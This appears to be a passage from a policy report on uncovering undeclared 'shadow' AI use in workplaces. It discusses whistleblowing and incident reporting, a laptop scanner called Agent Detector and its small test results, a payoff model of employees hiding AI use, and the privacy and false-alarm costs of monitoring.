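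### People who already know

Hidden systems are rarely hidden from everyone. If 30 employees know that a company has an undeclared system, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

If each person who knew about the system were ten times as likely to report it, the chance of it being reported would rise to 96%. The same increase would help little with a chatbot that only one doctor knows about. Reporting channels are therefore much better at exposing undeclared systems in companies than those used by individuals, and they cost much less than inspections.

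Most of the frontier AI frameworks compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* protect whistleblowers. The exceptions are New York's RAISE Act and the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul. Many of the frameworks also require incident reports. RAISE sets a 72-hour deadline, while California and the EU's code of practice vary it with the incident's severity.

Whistleblower protection covers cases that incident reporting misses, because an employee can report an undeclared system before it has harmed anyone. But the employee has to know that the system should have been declared. An engineer who reasonably believes an internal model is exempt has no reason to report it, so whistleblower protection works better when the rules about what to declare are clear.

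Incident reports can also come from outside the hospital. A pharmacist who receives a letter with an impossible dose can ask how the doctor wrote it, and might uncover a private chatbot that no scan of the hospital's computers would find. For this to work, the hospital has to accept reports of harm from any source, even when nobody knows yet whether AI was involved.

### A program that looks for hidden AI agents

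Employers can also search their own computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* presents and tests Agent Detector, a free program that checks Windows laptops once an hour for AI agents that are not on an approved list. When it finds one, it shows the user a notice about the employer's AI policy, which the user must acknowledge. It does not block anything or read what people type.

Agents are hard to recognise by their behaviour. An agent keeps a connection to a model open and runs commands on the laptop. Much of the ordinary software that programmers use does the same, but connects to something other than a model. The researchers call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but only one contacts an AI service. A detector that relies only on behaviour has to flag both or neither. Agent Detector therefore also tries to identify the service each program connects to, and checks the laptop's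 installed programs and settings for AI tools.

The researchers built 12 artificial agents and compared them with 9 harmless programs, including three behavioural twins. They ran every test five times on one laptop and counted an agent as found if the detector caught it in most runs.

| Method | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
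| Behaviour, certain kinds of program only | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, ordinary user account | 12 | 0 |
| Agent Detector, administrator account | 11 | 0 |

The sample is too small for reliable error rates. Finding all 12 agents is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and raising no false alarms on 9 harmless programs is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 34%. The researchers had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed on four of the agents and one of the harmless programs, so those five were no longer a fair test.

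The timing favoured detection too, because the scans took place within seconds of each agent's start. In a separate test of an agent that connected only from time to time, 40 scans at random intervals found it 15 times, or 38% (95% confidence interval 23% to 54%). If the agent worked all day and each scan had an independent 38% chance of finding it, five scans would find it about 90% of the time. With some AI providers, however, the program can recognise a connection only during its first few minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that stayed connected.

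The program also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, and it cannot detect agents that run in the cloud or on personal devices. The researchers designed it for employees who are not trying to hide anything, and accept that a determined employee could defeat it. Those who are not hiding anything may never have heard of the policy, and a notice could achieve more with them than a penalty.

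The researchers also argue that searching for unapproved tools will become more important because agents can create more of them. In their model, an organisation finds and retires a share δ of these tools each month, while the existing tools generate new ones at a rate b. If b is greater than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially. With b at 10% and δ at 5%, it grows by 5% a month even if employees add none. Raising δ to 15% stops the exponential growth, but in their example the number still settles at ten tools per employee. The researchers chose these figures to show how the model works, and nobody has measured b.

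### The worked example with better detection

In the invented organisation from the choice model, the owners hide all 40 illegible uses of AI. Each use is worth 5 to its owner and causes 4 units of harm, and the penalty for getting caught is 20. The legible uses, which go through review, cause another 30 units of harm. The table starts from the original figures and shows how the owners respond if the organisation changes the cost of review, the chance of detection, or both.

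| Cost of review | Chance of detection | Payoff from review | Payoff from hiding | Owners' choice | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | −1 | 3 | Hide | 190 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 | Hide | 190 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −1 | 1 | Hide | 190 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | Review | 110 |
| 6 | 0.3 | −1 | −1 | Give up | 30 |

Neither halving the cost of review nor doubling the chance of detection has any effect alone, but together they bring all 40 uses into review. Review halves the harm from these uses from 160 to 80, so total harm falls to 110. A manager who tried only one of the changes for a year would see no improvement and might abandon it.

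While review costs 6, owners will not submit these uses for review, however likely detection is, because the review costs more than the use is worth. Once the chance of detection passes 25%, the owners abandon the uses. Total harm then falls to 30, the lowest figure in the table, but the organisation loses 200 units of value.

Which result is better depends on how well the review works. If value and harm are in the same units, the 40 reviewed uses produce 200 units of value, cost 120 to review and cause 80 units of harm, which leaves nothing. Ending them also leaves nothing, so the two results are equally good. If the review removed three quarters of the harm instead of half, keeping the uses would be better by 40 units. If it removed only a quarter, ending them would be better by 40. (None of this includes the cost of detection, or the harm that might follow if a doctor gives up the chatbot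 and uses a worse source.)

### Phones, privacy and false alarms

The example assumes that owners cannot escape the stricter checks. A doctor can do so by moving the chatbot from a hospital computer to a phone. Suppose the chatbot is less convenient there and worth only 4, but the chance of detection is just 2%. Hiding it on the phone then has a payoff of

4 − 0.02 × 20 = 3.6

This is better than the payoff of 2 from a review with a burden of 3, so the owners would hide all 40 uses again. If the move also raised the harm of each use from 4 to 5, total harm would be 230, more than before the review existed. For owners to prefer review to the phone, its burden would have to be less than 1.4. Heavier monitoring of hospital computers can therefore backfire unless the official route is very easy.

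The hospital could reread a sample of patient letters for errors, whether or not anyone has declared a chatbot. It should not search doctors' phones. A city could send employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, and compare the responses. Such tests measure the harm directly, as the engineers' repeat readings did in Gujarat, and they work even if the reviewer does not know which software is involved.

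Monitoring also affects employees' privacy, even when nobody evades it. Agent Detector collects little information, but an hourly record of who is running which agent adds up to a timeline of when each person works with AI. Under European data protection law, employers need a legal basis for such monitoring and may collect only the data necessary for it. Clicking on a notice doesn't count as consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse. French employers with at least 50 staff must also consult their works council before introducing monitoring, and France's data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive.

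False alarms would affect many people in a large organisation, because most staff don't run unapproved agents. If 50 of an employer's 1,000 staff ran one, a detector that found 80% of the agents and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would produce 40 correct alerts and about 48 false ones. The test of Agent Detector was too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 5%. In that test, the simpler rule that examined any program's behaviour also flagged a common code editor and Windows File Explorer. Programmers would be wrongly flagged most often, because their normal work looks most like an agent's.

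Even a correct alert may point to something harmless. Kirlappos and colleagues studied employees who broke security rules but took their own precautions, and a doctor who asks a chatbot about published research puts no patient data at risk. If the hospital treats every case like these as misconduct, staff will stop telling colleagues what they've tried, and the hospital will lose the tips it needs to find the dangerous uses. Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and those were the plants that cleaned up. The hospital could similarly start with a conversation and reserve penalties for people who put patients at risk or lie about what they did.
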